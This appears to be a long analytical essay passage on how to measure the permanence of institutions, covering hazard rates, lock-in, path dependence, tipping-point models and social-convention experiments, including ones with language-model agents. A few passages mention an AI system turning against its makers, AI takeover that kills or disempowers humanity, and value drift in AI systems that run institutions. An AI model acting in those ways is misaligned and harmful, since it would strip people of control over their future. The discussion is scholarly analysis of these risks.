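Ord describes Laplace's method for estimating the chance of something that has not yet happened, which uses an urn containing an unknown mixture of black and white balls. If we consider every mixture equally likely at the start, draw *n* balls, putting each one back, and find that all are white, the chance that the next is black is 1/(*n* + 2). If we treat each year of a treaty's survival as a white ball, a treaty that has lasted two hundred years has a one in 202 chance of ending next year, and about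 a 33 per cent chance of ending within the next century. But if we count the same history as two draws of a century each, the chance for the next century is 25 per cent. For a brand new treaty, the rule gives a chance of one half whether the first period is a year or a century, so it is of little use for arrangements that have no history.

A long record can set an upper limit on a hazard rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that humanity's natural risk of extinction is below one in 870,000 per year, based on the history of large natural catastrophes and how long other mammal species typically survive. This method can limit the estimated risk from asteroids and volcanoes, but not the risk that a new kind of AI system will turn against its makers, because there is no long record of such systems.

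One can also estimate each hazard separately. Engineers can measure how often hardware fails, astronomers can estimate the frequency of impacts, and the record of past states gives a starting figure for revolutions. However, the total is only as certain as the estimate for its largest part. Tarsney is reasonably confident that the total rate in his model is below one in a hundred per year, but he cannot rule out one in 10²⁰ or less. A rate of one in a hundred gives a half-life of about 70 years, while one in 10²⁰ gives a half-life billions of times the age of the universe.

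Tarsney argues that one should calculate the survival probability for each possible rate and average the results, and that it is a mistake to choose a single best guess from such a range. If an institution is equally likely to have a 10 per cent or a 0.01 per cent chance of ending each century, its chance of lasting ten thousand years is about 50 per cent. Averaging the two rates first gives a rate of about 5 per cent per century, and only a 0.6 per cent chance of lasting that long. Over long periods, nearly all the chance of survival comes from the possibility that the rate is very low.

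Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman don't give a hazard rate for AI-based institutions. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and say the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20 per cent. Both figures are probabilities that such stability is feasible, not that anyone will achieve it. The objection counts against claims to know the exact hazard rate of an unprecedented regime, but we can still compare hazards and work out how low a rate a forecast requires.

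### Who could end it, and at what price?

A hazard rate also does not show who could end an arrangement or how difficult it would be for them. Suppose that one regime faces twenty revolts a century, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of success. Another has rulers who decide to abolish it about once in a thousand years and always succeed. Both regimes have a hazard of about 0.1 a century and a half-life of about 690 years, but someone who wanted to end them would need to strengthen the revolts in the first and persuade the rulers in the second.

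The natural reply is to report separately how often each group is likely to attempt a change and how likely it is to succeed. In this example, a single attempt has a 0.5 per cent chance of ending one regime and is certain to end the other. This approach also suits institutions that only certain people's decisions could change, because almost all of their hazard is the chance that those people will want a change.

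A single combined rate is enough for a forecast, but an opponent of the regime who is deciding what to do also needs to know the reversal cost.

### What counts as ending

The hazard rate also depends on how we describe the arrangement, as it did with the pathogen treaty, which is much more likely to be reworded than to disappear. This problem is limited because the rates for different descriptions come in a known order. Anything that ended the ban on pathogens would also end "the ban under its original text", so the stricter description always has a hazard at least as high. A forecaster who is unsure which description matters can give rates for both.

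Gradual change is harder to handle because the arrangement may not end in any particular year. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman discuss this problem for an institution whose AI systems have to apply old goals to a changing world. The systems must learn new facts, so if they reach a new judgement, it may be a sensible response to those facts or a sign that their values have drifted.

They suggest three signs of drift. A system's new wishes may contradict the original values so plainly that any sensible listener would notice. An earlier version of the system may hear a fair summary of the new reasoning and be confident that this reasoning breaks a rule the earlier version never wanted broken. Or the system's conclusions may depend on something the system itself considers irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments. An institution could check for this last sign by giving copies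 of the original system the same evidence in different orders and comparing their answers.

Such tests could date the end of an arrangement, but only if someone has kept a copy of the original judge. They wouldn't work for an old constitution, because nobody can ask its drafters whether a modern court has misread it.

Forecasters must also decide how to treat interruptions, because the survival formula covers only the time until an arrangement first ends. Suppose that governments let the pathogen treaty lapse once every two hundred years on average, and take ten years each time to sign it again. The treaty would have less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years without a break, yet it would be in force about 95 per cent of the time. That would be permanent enough for many laws, but perhaps not for a ban on engineered pathogens, since a single ten-year gap could be long enough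 for someone to build and release one.

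## Permanence measured by lasting influence on the future

Suppose the United States or China becomes the world's dominant power after someone builds superintelligent AI. The winner's system of government might then change beyond recognition over a thousand years, so a low hazard rate would not describe it. But the distant future might still be better or worse, on average, because of which country won. This example comes from MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), the essay series that includes *Persistent Path-Dependence*. In MacAskill's 2022 book, as Hanson read it on Overcoming Bias, value lock-in meant a time when the values that control actions stop changing. By 2025 MacAskill had made a broader idea central, persistent path dependence, which can occur whether or not anything stops changing.

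### Contingent, persistent and significant

MacAskill is answering people who think that the effects of our actions "wash out", meaning that after some date they make no predictable difference, or a negligible one, to how good the world is. An effect escapes this objection only if it is contingent, persistent and significant. A contingent effect could easily have failed to occur if history had gone differently. A persistent effect is one we should expect to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's life. A significant effect predictably changes how good we should expect even the very distant future to be.

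The ageing of the Sun is persistent and significant but not contingent, because nothing in human history could have prevented it. A spelling reform could be contingent and last as long as writing does without making the world noticeably better or worse.

MacAskill thinks that many past events have met all three conditions so far. Before the industrial revolution, an invention could bring forward the whole course of technological progress and so make every later generation richer, even if nobody uses the invention any more. However, this head start would disappear if there were one day no technology left to discover, because a civilisation that started late would eventually catch up.

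### Lock-in as a fall in uncertainty

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, defines lock-in in a way that fits this view. Under its definition, a feature of the world is locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. Far fewer outcomes then have more than a trivial probability.

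Suppose that before a war six constitutions each have a fair chance of eventually governing the world, and that after it two of them have a combined 95 per cent chance. Lock-in has occurred, even if neither constitution will come into force for another century. In the case that most concerns Finnveden and his colleagues, all powerful actors come to hold values from a much smaller range than before and are very unlikely to leave that range. The values need not last until the end of civilisation. Finnveden and his colleagues would still count it as lock-in if the values held for a billion years and changed only when humanity's descendants met aliens.

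MacAskill regards this as the best definition available, but says it doesn't clearly separate lock-in from other path dependence, because "notable" uncertainty and a "significant" reduction are matters of degree. If the war had left four constitutions in contention instead of two, some people would call the result lock-in and others wouldn't, and the definition wouldn't settle the disagreement. He therefore uses the word only as shorthand for a large amount of path dependence. While drafting the essay, he also found that the word confused people and could lead them to underestimate how much good smaller changes might do.

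The older sense is still used, even in MacAskill's own work. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) uses "lock-in" for civilisation entering a state that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. Their definition also covers entering the state's basin of attraction, the set of conditions from which a society tends to move towards it.

### How influence fades

One way to measure lasting influence is to ask how much the present state of the world still tells us about its state at some later time. A simple model, with invented figures, shows how this differs from survival. Suppose that a world government is either open or closed to dissent, and that it has a 5 per cent chance each century of switching, whichever state it is in. If it is open today, the chance that it will be open after *n* centuries is

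½ + ½ × 0.9ⁿ

If it is closed today, the chance is ½ − ½ × 0.9ⁿ. The difference between the two chances is 0.9ⁿ, which is also the correlation between the state today and the state after *n* centuries. A correlation of 1 would mean that today's state determined the later one, and a correlation of 0 would mean that the two were unrelated. For any chance of switching *p*, the correlation is (1 − 2*p*)ⁿ.

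| Centuries from now | Chance of no switch | Chance of being in today's state | Correlation with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 0.90 |
| 10 | 60% | 67% | 0.35 |
| 50 | 8% | 50.3% | 0.005 |

After ten centuries the government has a 60 per cent chance of never having switched, but the correlation between its state then and its state today is only 0.35. This correlation is the 67 per cent chance that it is in today's state minus the 33 per cent chance that it has switched an odd number of times and is in the opposite state, which is about 35 per cent. After fifty centuries, someone who knew how the government began could predict its state only slightly better than by tossing a coin.

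This is an exact version of the wash-out objection. If we add up the differences for every future century, a government that starts open can expect only ten more open centuries than one that starts closed, however long civilisation lasts. If civilisation lasts a million years, those ten centuries are 0.1% of the total, which is too small to be the meaningful fraction that MacAskill requires.

Influence can also outlast the state that produced it. If the government had a 95 per cent chance of switching between open and closed each century, its chance of going ten centuries without a switch would be about one in ten trillion. Yet its starting state and its state ten centuries later would still have a correlation of 0.35, because the alternation would be regular enough for the first to help predict the second. But the starting state would make little difference to the value of the future as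 a whole, since open and closed centuries would come in nearly equal numbers whichever came first.

### What would defeat the objection

Influence lasts if the chance of switching falls quickly enough. If that chance is 5 per cent in the first century and halves every century after that, the correlation with today levels off at about 0.81. A commenter on MacAskill's EA Forum summary of his essay, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, gave a reason to expect such a fall. The commenter argued that changes in technology, the economy and population cause much of the change in values and institutions, so social change should slow if those causes slow greatly after a burst of AI-driven growth and the settlement of space.

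Another commenter on the same LessWrong post argued that the ability to redesign oneself and one's descendants would work like faster evolution. Some people would fix their values permanently, the commenter said, but they would lose to rivals who could still adapt. In the model, this would raise the chance of switching and make today's influence fade sooner. In a further comment, someone doubted that settlements in different star systems could communicate often enough to stay alike. But lasting influence doesn't require uniformity, because the settlements could grow apart while the share of space that each group first claimed still affected what happened there.

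Influence also lasts if the government can become stuck in either state. Suppose that each century begins with a 10 per cent chance that the current state becomes permanent, and that otherwise the government has the usual 5 per cent chance of switching. The correlation between today's state and the final one is then 0.53. If the chance of becoming stuck is only 1 per cent a century, the correlation is 0.09, because the government will probably switch several times before it gets stuck. Today's state therefore has much more influence on the final one if lock-in happens early.

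Today's state can influence the distant future only if the government can get stuck in more than one state. If it could get stuck only in the closed state, it would end up closed however it began. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which spins unpredictably before the ball settles in a slot. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks past upheaval proves there will always be more. But the ball's position early in the spin is little help in predicting where it will land, so an end to upheaval doesn't by itself give our present choices lasting influence.

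MacAskill and Assadi consider whether any civilisation good enough to survive will converge on a near-best form. If so, it would not matter much which surviving civilisation we began with. They find this implausible, because an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid arguments that would change his mind.

### Is extinction a special case?

MacAskill argues that the effects of human extinction might partly wash out, although many people who expect other effects to wash out make an exception for extinction. Another species or aliens might take humanity's place, as in Tarsney's model. He thinks another species more likely than not would replace us if most other mammals survived, and that if no other species on Earth did, the odds that aliens would are about even. If their civilisations would be as good as ours on average, preventing extinction might be worth 75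 per cent less than it seems.

The exception also doesn't cover AI takeover. An AI that killed or disempowered humanity would probably build a civilisation of its own. Anyone who thinks this would make the long-run future worse is assuming that we can predict how two civilisations will differ in value over a very long time. MacAskill sees no strong reason to allow such predictions about AI and humans but not about the United States and China.

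MacAskill and Assadi imagine a choice about whether to accept a strong world government. It would reduce the risk that terrorists cause human extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but its authoritarian rule would make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at all future times. If the future without that government has a value of 100, provided humanity survives, then refusing the government is worth 99 and accepting it is worth 95. If the damage lasted only for the first 1,000 years of a million-year future, accepting it would be worth almost 100, so the right decision depends almost entirely on whether the damage lasts.

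### A third of the variance

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of the fall to events other than human extinction or AI taking power from people. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread around their average. For example, suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with even odds. The variance is then 2,500. If events this century changed the chance of the good outcome to either 79 or 21 per cent, the variance would fall by about a third, to 1,659. A fall of this size would be important, but much would remain undecided.

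MacAskill presents the figure as his own view and does not derive it from a model or a stated range of possible values. His arguments about AI and concentrated power give reasons to expect some fall, but they support a tenth or a half about as well as a third. The size of the fall also depends on how one values the best futures. If a few of them would be thousands of times better than the rest, nearly all the variance comes from the small chance of reaching them, and an event that left that chance unchanged would hardly affect the variance.

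### Knowing which way the influence runs

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a reply on the EA Forum, finds his case for contingency and persistence surprisingly strong but finds no evidence for significance. It argues that narrowing the range of possible futures may do little to change their expected value. Immortality, for instance, would shape society. It might keep the same rulers in power indefinitely, as MacAskill fears, but people who lived for thousands of years might learn from their mistakes and become much wiser than we are.

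For any single observer, a fall in variance and a change in expected value go together. The average amount by which new information reduces the variance equals the variance of the revised expectations. In the example above, the expected value moves from 50 to either 79 or 21, a change of 29 in either case. The square of 29 is 841, the amount by which the variance fell.

The objection still holds if the observer knows more than we do. Someone who had watched millions of civilisations might know whether immortality tends to make them better, so its arrival would change her expectations. But we might know only that immortality would have a large effect. Our own expectation would then stay the same, whereas MacAskill's condition of significance requires it to change.

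He does offer evidence of this kind about dictatorship. He argues that people who seize power over the whole world are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, and that a dictator never has to face opposing arguments. The reply's claim that he has no evidence is therefore too harsh, though the reply is right that immortality and self-modification could plausibly turn out either way.

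The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel takes this doubt much further in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, arguing that we cannot justifiably guess which present actions are more likely to have good effects a billion or more years from now. He says we cannot be justified in thinking that even nuclear war or human extinction is more likely to have bad consequences than good ones on that timescale. His argument leaves open whether we can predict the effects of our actions over a thousand years.

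### Rash and considered decisions

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede a weakness in their definition of lock-in. A dictator might order AI systems to enforce a creed he adopted last week, while another society might have debated its principles for five hundred years and still be willing to give them up if someone showed that they were wrong. If each has a 95 per cent chance of keeping its values for a million years, the definition counts them as equally locked in.

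MacAskill's condition of contingency sometimes distinguishes the debating society from the dictator. If people who think for long enough tend to reach the same principles wherever they start, the society's values depend little on the accidents of its history, while the dictator's creed depends on who happened to win power. But careful thinkers might reach different conclusions from different starting points, in which case the society's principles would be contingent too.

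A more direct test is to ask how likely the values would be to change if someone found a very strong argument against them. The dictator's AI systems might have almost no chance of abandoning the creed, while the society might have a 90 per cent chance of changing its principles. The society's values would then probably last mainly because anyone is unlikely to find such an argument after five centuries of debate.

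## Permanence as a threshold: hysteresis and tipping points

The last way to measure permanence is by hysteresis, where a change persists after its cause is gone, as when the pathogen treaty outlasts the fear that led governments to sign it. On this view, an arrangement is permanent in practice once conditions pass a tipping point, where a slight increase in pressure causes a large change that restoring the old conditions would not undo.

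### A model with two stable states

The simplest equation that behaves in this way is

d*x*/d*t* = *r* + *x* − *x*³

Here *x* is the state of a society, *r* is the outside pressure on it, and d*x*/d*t* is how fast the state changes. *Dynamics of Tipping Cascades on Complex Networks* (2019) describes a slightly more general version of this equation as a minimal model of ecosystems with alternative stable states, and applies it to ice sheets and ocean circulation.

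For the treaty, *x* could measure how far governments rely on the ban for their safety. When *x* is negative, they budget and plan for war expecting to have the weapons. When it is positive, they expect that nobody will have them. The pressure *r* could be public fear of pathogens minus the military temptation to use them. The linear term *x* represents self-reinforcement. Governments that rely on the ban hire inspectors and close weapons laboratories, which makes them rely on it more, while governments that rely on weapons build more of them. The term −*x*³ keeps either tendency from growing without limit.

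If *r* is zero, the state stays constant at *x* = −1, 0 and 1. A society that starts below zero settles at −1, where governments are armed, and one that starts above zero settles at 1, where they rely on the ban. For example, a society at −0.9 drifts back to −1, and one at 0.1 moves away from zero towards 1.

Suppose governments are armed and fear of pathogens slowly grows. When *r* reaches 0.2, the armed state has moved from −1 to −0.88 and the dividing line from 0 to −0.21. The two meet when *r* reaches the square root of 4/27, or about 0.385, the critical value that *Complex networks of interacting stochastic tipping elements* (2021) gives for this equation. Beyond that value, the armed state no longer exists, and *x* rises to about 1.15.

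If the fear then fades, *x* falls to 1.09 when *r* is back at 0.2, and to 1 when *r* is back at zero. The pressure is now the same as at the start, but governments still rely on the ban. They return to weapons only if *r* falls below −0.385, which requires as much pressure against the ban as it took to create it. Between the two thresholds, we can't determine from the pressure alone which state the society is in.

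The stronger the self-reinforcement, the farther apart the thresholds are. If we replace *x* in the equation with *bx*, where *b* is the strength of the self-reinforcement, the general formula in *Modelling nonlinear dynamics of interacting tipping elements on complex networks* (2020) puts the thresholds at ±√(4*b*³/27). Halving *b* from 1 to 0.5 moves them from ±0.385 to ±0.136. If *b* is zero or negative, there are no thresholds, and the society returns to its old state whenever the pressure returns to its old level. For example, a treaty would lapse when the fear that produced it faded if no careers or budgets had come to depend on it.

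Some changes have no reachable return threshold. If *r* consisted only of public fear, it could not fall below zero, and no decline in fear would end the ban. *Tipping to Climate Action* (2025) models a similar case, in which a committed minority promotes one opinion and never gives it up. Once the minority is large enough, everyone adopts its opinion. The minority can then shrink without undoing the change, because nobody is left to argue for the old view.

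The speed of a change can matter as well as its size. *Tipping points in open systems* (2011), a study of the climate, distinguishes tipping caused by crossing a threshold from tipping caused by random shocks or by rapid change. In one example of rapid change, the stable state moves steadily and the system lags behind it. The system can keep up with slow movement indefinitely, but above a critical speed it falls so far behind that it tips, even though a stable state exists at every moment. By analogy, a government might adapt to a new technology that spread over fifty years but collapse if the same technology spread in five.

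### Why firms enter late and leave late

Hysteresis can also arise without self-reinforcement. *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) analysed a firm that can enter or leave a market while the price of its product moves at random. Entering and leaving both cost money that the firm can't recover. If it enters now, it loses the chance to wait and see whether the price falls, and if it leaves now, it may have to pay to re-enter if the price recovers. Dixit found that the firm should enter only when the price exceeds its running cost plus the interest on the entry cost, by a margin that allows for this uncertainty. It should leave only when the price is below its running cost minus the interest on the exit cost, again by a margin.

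An invented example shows how large the margins can be. Suppose the running cost is 100 a year, entry costs 200, exit costs 40 and the interest rate is 5 per cent. If the price never changed, the firm would enter at any price above 110 and leave at any price below 98. If the price has no trend but typically moves by 22 per cent in a year, Dixit's model gives an entry price of about 169 and an exit price of about 67. At a price of 120 the firm might be in the market or out of it, depending on which of those two prices was reached last.

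Dixit found that the effect is significant even when the unrecoverable costs are small. If entry cost 2 and exit 0.4 in this example, the firm would still wait until the price reached about 110 to enter, and would stay until it fell to about 91. *Investment and Hysteresis* (Dixit 1992) uses this reasoning to explain why firms stay in business for long periods while making operating losses. Governments may treat the treaty's inspectorate the same way. They might not found one in a year when fear of pathogens was low, but once they have paid for it, they have reason to keep it through such a year in case the fear returns.

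### From the height of a barrier to a hazard rate

In the cubic model so far, only a change in pressure could move the society from one state to the other. Scandals, elections and border clashes also disturb it from day to day. We can picture the society as a ball in a landscape with two valleys, one at *x* = −1 and one at *x* = 1, and a hill between them. The height of the landscape at *x* is

*V*(*x*) = −*rx* − *x*²/2 + *x*⁴/4

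and the ball rolls downhill at a speed equal to the slope. When *r* is zero, the valleys are at a height of −1/4 and the hilltop is at 0, so the barrier is 1/4 high.

Random shocks push the ball about, and occasionally enough of them go the same way to carry it over the hill. Let *s*² be the variance of the shocks per unit of time. If the shocks are small, the mean wait before the ball first crosses is roughly

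*K* × exp(2 × barrier height / *s*²)

where *K* depends on how sharply the valley and the hilltop curve. This is Kramers' law, named after the physicist Hendrik Kramers. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, reviews its history and notes that mathematicians fully proved the general version only in 2004.

With *r* at zero, *K* is about 4.4. Halving the variance *s*² from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the exponential from about 148 to about 22,000, and the mean wait from about 660 time units to about 98,000. Halving the variance again would lengthen the mean wait to about 2.2 billion time units. In one time unit, the society recovers from 86 per cent of a small disturbance.

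Berglund also describes how, when shocks are small, the time to escape follows an exponential distribution, so the hazard rate is constant. If we treat one time unit as a year, for illustration, the chance that the arrangement ends within a century is about 14 per cent when *s*² is 0.1 and about 0.1 per cent when it is 0.05.

The barrier is similar to a reversal cost, because it measures how much of the society's tendency to return the shocks must overcome. If we know the size of the shocks, we can calculate the hazard rate from the barrier, or vice versa. With *s*² at 0.05, each additional 0.05 of barrier height makes the wait about seven times longer, ignoring the small change in *K*.

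Pressure well short of the threshold can have a large effect too. Raising *r* from zero to 0.2 lowers the barrier to leaving the armed state from 0.25 to 0.08 and raises the barrier to leaving the treaty to 0.48. With *s*² at 0.05, the mean wait to leave the armed state falls from 98,000 time units to roughly 150, while the mean wait to leave the treaty rises to about 900 million. A society may therefore tip long before the pressure reaches the threshold of 0.385, and be very unlikely to tip back while the pressure lasts.

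### When one large shock is enough

Kramers' law assumes the shocks are small and numerous, so crossing the barrier takes an unlikely run of them in one direction. *First exit times of solutions of non-linear stochastic differential equations* (Imkeller and Pavlyukevich, 2004) studies what happens when some shocks are heavy-tailed, which makes very large ones rare but far more common than under a bell curve. The work grew out of research on Greenland ice cores, which record abrupt warmings of 5 to 10 degrees around the North Atlantic during the last ice age.

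They found that the system then escapes in a single jump, and that the wait depends on the distance from the bottom of the valley to its edge rather than on the height of the barrier. The wait also depends much less on the size of the shocks. With the type of shock that an earlier analysis had found in the ice-core data, halving their size makes the mean wait only 3.4 times longer. Under Kramers' law, the same halving, which reduces *s*² from 0.1 to 0.025, makes it 3.3 million times longer.

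Suppose a regime learns to respond twice as forcefully to every disturbance, which doubles the barrier without moving the valleys. If it faces only small shocks, with *s*² at 0.1, its mean survival time rises from 660 to about 49,000 time units. If it faces rare, very large shocks, its survival time hardly changes, because one of them can carry the society past the dividing line before the regime's response has much effect. A government's record of suppressing every protest for fifty years is therefore weak evidence about whether it would survive an invasion.

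It is also unclear whether societies have a landscape. *Exact Scaling Theory of Social Tipping Phenomena in Finite Populations* (2026) analyses the sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model, in which each person joins a movement once a large enough share of others has joined, and never leaves. Nothing in the model corresponds to the height of a landscape. Berglund points out that mathematicians can still calculate the exponent in the waiting time for many systems without a landscape. But they need to know the equations that govern the system, and nobody knows these for a real government. The figures from Kramers' law are therefore best read as an illustration of how sensitive lock-in could be to the size of everyday shocks, not as a forecast for any particular regime.

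### Overturning a convention in the laboratory

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested whether a convention has a tipping point by trying to overturn one. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the members of a group met in random pairs, and each partner chose a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Nobody could see the whole group's choices, but every group quickly settled on a single name.

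The experimenters then added confederates who always used a different name. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 per cent (21 per cent at most), the old name survived, and on average only 6 per cent of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where confederates made up 25 per cent or more, most of the other members adopted the new name. Two of the groups differed by a single confederate, and the new name took over only in the group with the extra one.

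Centola and colleagues do not regard 25 per cent as a universal threshold. Earlier estimates ranged from 10 to 40 per cent. In their model, people choose the name that has worked best in the encounters they remember, so a longer memory raises the share needed to change the convention, though that share stays well below half. The experiment made switching easy, because each player earned more by matching a partner and nobody had grown up with the old name or had religious reasons to keep it. When the researchers gave the simulated people a bias towards the established convention, the committed minority needed to be only slightly larger. But a bias towards a name in a simulation may be a poor guide to loyalty to a faith or a constitution.

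Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar game with populations of AI agents, using copies of a single language model in each population. In each interaction, two agents chose between the letters Q and M, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent could remember only its last few interactions. Agents with no history showed no significant preference, but after repeated play their populations settled on M more often than on Q. With two of the four models, they settled on M in all 40 runs. The researchers therefore call M the strong convention and Q the weak one.

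They next started populations with everyone using the same letter and added agents committed to the other.

| Language model | Agents in the population | Committed agents needed to overturn the strong convention | Committed agents needed to overturn the weak convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
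| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because the Llama 3 agents had shorter memories and the researchers ran only three trials of each kind with them, against ten with the others. Still, the number of committed agents needed differed greatly between the two directions of change. One committed agent could move a population of 48 Llama 3 agents from Q to M, but moving one from M to Q took six. The Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without any committed agents, and overturning M then took ten of 24.

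The cubic model can represent this difference if we add a constant bias of *c* to the outside pressure. The thresholds then move from 0.385 and −0.385 to 0.385 − *c* and −0.385 − *c*. With a bias of 0.2 towards the upper state, it takes a pressure of 0.185 to reach that state and −0.585 to leave it. If the bias is greater than 0.385, the lower state is not stable even with no outside pressure, which resembles what happened to Q among the Llama 3.1 agents. Anyone who measured how easily a society entered an arrangement could therefore badly underestimate how hard it would be to leave.

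A test of hysteresis would also have to check that a convention survives once nobody is committed to it. Ashery and colleagues checked this by starting populations with a shared convention and no committed agents. The convention remained stable in every case except Q among the Llama 3.1 agents. So in the stable cases, withdrawing a successful minority should not bring the old convention back. Its supporters would need a committed minority of their own to restore it.

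Populations of 24 agents are small enough for chance to affect the outcome. *Indirect tipping* (2026) studied populations of up to 10,000 language-model agents and found that as the population grew, the outcome became more predictable and the share of committed agents required for tipping approached a fixed value. It is less clear what these results imply about people. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) calls social simulations with language models "an emerging but still unreliable methodology", because the agents behave inconsistently and show biases. The results are more direct evidence about groups of AI systems, whose conventions could become hard to change even if no single system had a preference.

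### Can anyone locate the threshold in advance?

Historians can usually identify a tipping point only after a society has passed it. Granovetter's model may explain why. If one person in a group of a hundred would protest alone, a second would join one protester, a third would join two, and so on, all hundred end up protesting. If the second person would instead join only two or more protesters, the protest stops at one. A survey of both groups beforehand would have found them almost identical.

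Laboratory work shows that tipping points can be predicted when experimenters can measure the people involved. Centola and colleagues chose minority sizes on either side of an expected threshold, although they set the memory length in their model using the behaviour of the same participants. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, by Andreoni and colleagues, players' preferences shifted gradually away from an established norm, and each player had to weigh the benefit of abandoning it against the pressure to conform. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure* credits this experiment with showing that measurable features of a population can predict where its tipping point lies. Historical societies can't be rerun as experiments. Their members may also hide what they would do, especially under a dictatorship, so an observer can't see the distribution of personal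 thresholds that the forecast requires.

Nobody has defined *x* for a real society in a way that others have to accept. Reliance on a treaty could be measured by money spent on inspection, the number of weapons laboratories closed or what generals say in private, and these may change at different times. A loose enough definition makes almost any rapid change look like a tipping point. The review *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026) cites a critique titled "Social tipping points everywhere?—Patterns and risks of overuse".

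The threshold view does not need a precise scale for *x*, because its central claim is about what happens when a pressure is applied and then removed. If fear of pathogens rises and then falls but the treaty stays, the claim has some support under any reasonable measure of reliance. However, a treaty that governments would abandon forty years after the fear had gone would seem permanent to someone who checked after ten. The test therefore has to last longer than the society normally takes to adjust, which may be several generations for a constitution or a religion.

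Researchers have also looked for warning signals. In the cubic model, recovery from small disturbances slows as *r* approaches the threshold. An armed society undoes 86 per cent of a small disturbance in one time unit when *r* is zero, but only 17 per cent when *r* is 0.38, just below the threshold. In principle, an observer who saw a government taking longer and longer to recover from minor crises could infer that it was close to tipping.

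Slowing recovery gives a warning only when a society approaches the threshold gradually. A large shock can tip a society that had been recovering quickly until then. Recovery can also slow for other reasons, such as a shortage of money, and a society may have too few comparable crises in a century to show a trend. The absence of a warning is therefore poor evidence of safety, although a clear slowing would still justify a closer look at what holds the arrangement in place. The signal also disappears once the society has tipped. In the model, a society that has just crossed the threshold at 0.385 and settled into the treaty recovers from 95 per cent of a small disturbance in one time unit, so it looks more stable than it did before the pressure began.

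## Whether arrangements become more durable as they last

An arrangement's hazard rate may fall, rise or stay constant as it ages. If it falls, the arrangement is strengthening, so anyone who wants to change it should act early. If it rises, the arrangement is decaying, so its opponents may do better to wait. If it is constant, the arrangement's age doesn't affect how likely it is to end. MacAskill's comparison of history to cooling glass implies that arrangements strengthen as they age.

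Living things follow all three patterns, and Ord notes that population ecologists classify species by them. An adult human's risk of death rises with age. For many insects, frogs and grasses the risk falls, because they produce huge numbers of young and protect few of them. A constitution's risk of ending could fall with age as it gains loyal officials and a settled body of case law, or rise as it accumulates exceptions, debts and enemies.

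### The Lindy effect

The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that have lasted longer to have longer futures. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it in 1982 after an anecdote about predicting comedians' careers, set in a New York deli called Lindy's. Nassim Taleb, a former derivatives trader who writes about risk, developed the idea in *Antifragile* (2012). He argued that a book that has been in print for forty years can be expected to stay in print for another forty, and that if it survives ten more years, it can then be expected to last another fifty. He took this as a sign that the book becomes more robust as it ages.

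In its broad form, the Lindy effect means only that remaining life increases with age. In its narrow form, it means that either the mean or the median remaining life equals age, and Ord points out that these two versions are incompatible.

*Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien technology might last, shows that if expected remaining life is proportional to age, as in the mean version, lifespans must follow a power law. The expected remaining life at age *t* is the area under the survival curve *S* beyond *t*, divided by *S*(*t*). If we set this equal to *t* and differentiate, we get a hazard rate of 2/*t*. In the median version, the chance of survival halves whenever age doubles, which gives a hazard rate of 1/*t*.

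For a 200-year-old constitution, the mean version gives a hazard of 1 per cent a year, a 25 per cent chance of lasting another 200 years and a 1 per cent chance of reaching the age of 2,000. The median version gives a hazard of 0.5 per cent a year and chances of 50 per cent and 10 per cent. Under the mean version, the constitution will more likely than not end within 83 years, even though its mean remaining life is 200 years, because a small chance of a very long life raises the mean. Under the median version, the mean remaining life is infinite. Ord warns that such a mean depends entirely on lifespans far longer than any in the data.

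A forecast based on age can succeed even if things do not become more durable as they last. The astrophysicist Richard Gott assumed that we observe a thing at a random moment in its life, so its remaining life is as likely to be longer than its age as shorter. Ord reports that in 1993 Gott used this assumption to give 95 per cent ranges for how much longer the 44 plays then on Broadway would run. By 2016, 42 of them had closed, all within their ranges. Gott's ranges also held for 94 per cent of 313 world leaders. But Ord shows that if we guess, in every year of every life, that the remaining life equals the age, half the guesses will be too high and half too low in any population, even humans, whose hazard rate rises with age.

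### How survivors can look safer when nothing has hardened

Suppose a thousand arrangements begin at the same time. Eight hundred are fragile, with a 10 per cent chance of ending each century, and two hundred are permanent. The average hazard is 8 per cent per century. After ten centuries, about 279 of the fragile arrangements and all two hundred permanent ones remain, so 48 per cent of the original thousand have survived. Permanent arrangements now make up 42 per cent of the survivors, up from 20 per cent at the start, and the average hazard has fallen to 5.8 per cent. The average fell because many fragile arrangements ended, even though no individual arrangement became more durable.

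The early loss of fragile arrangements can hide decay in those that survive. If every arrangement's hazard rose by a tenth of a percentage point each century, then over ten centuries the hazard of the fragile kind would rise from 10 to 11 per cent and that of the safe kind from zero to 1 per cent. The average hazard among the survivors would still fall from 8 to 6.8 per cent, even though each had become more likely to end.

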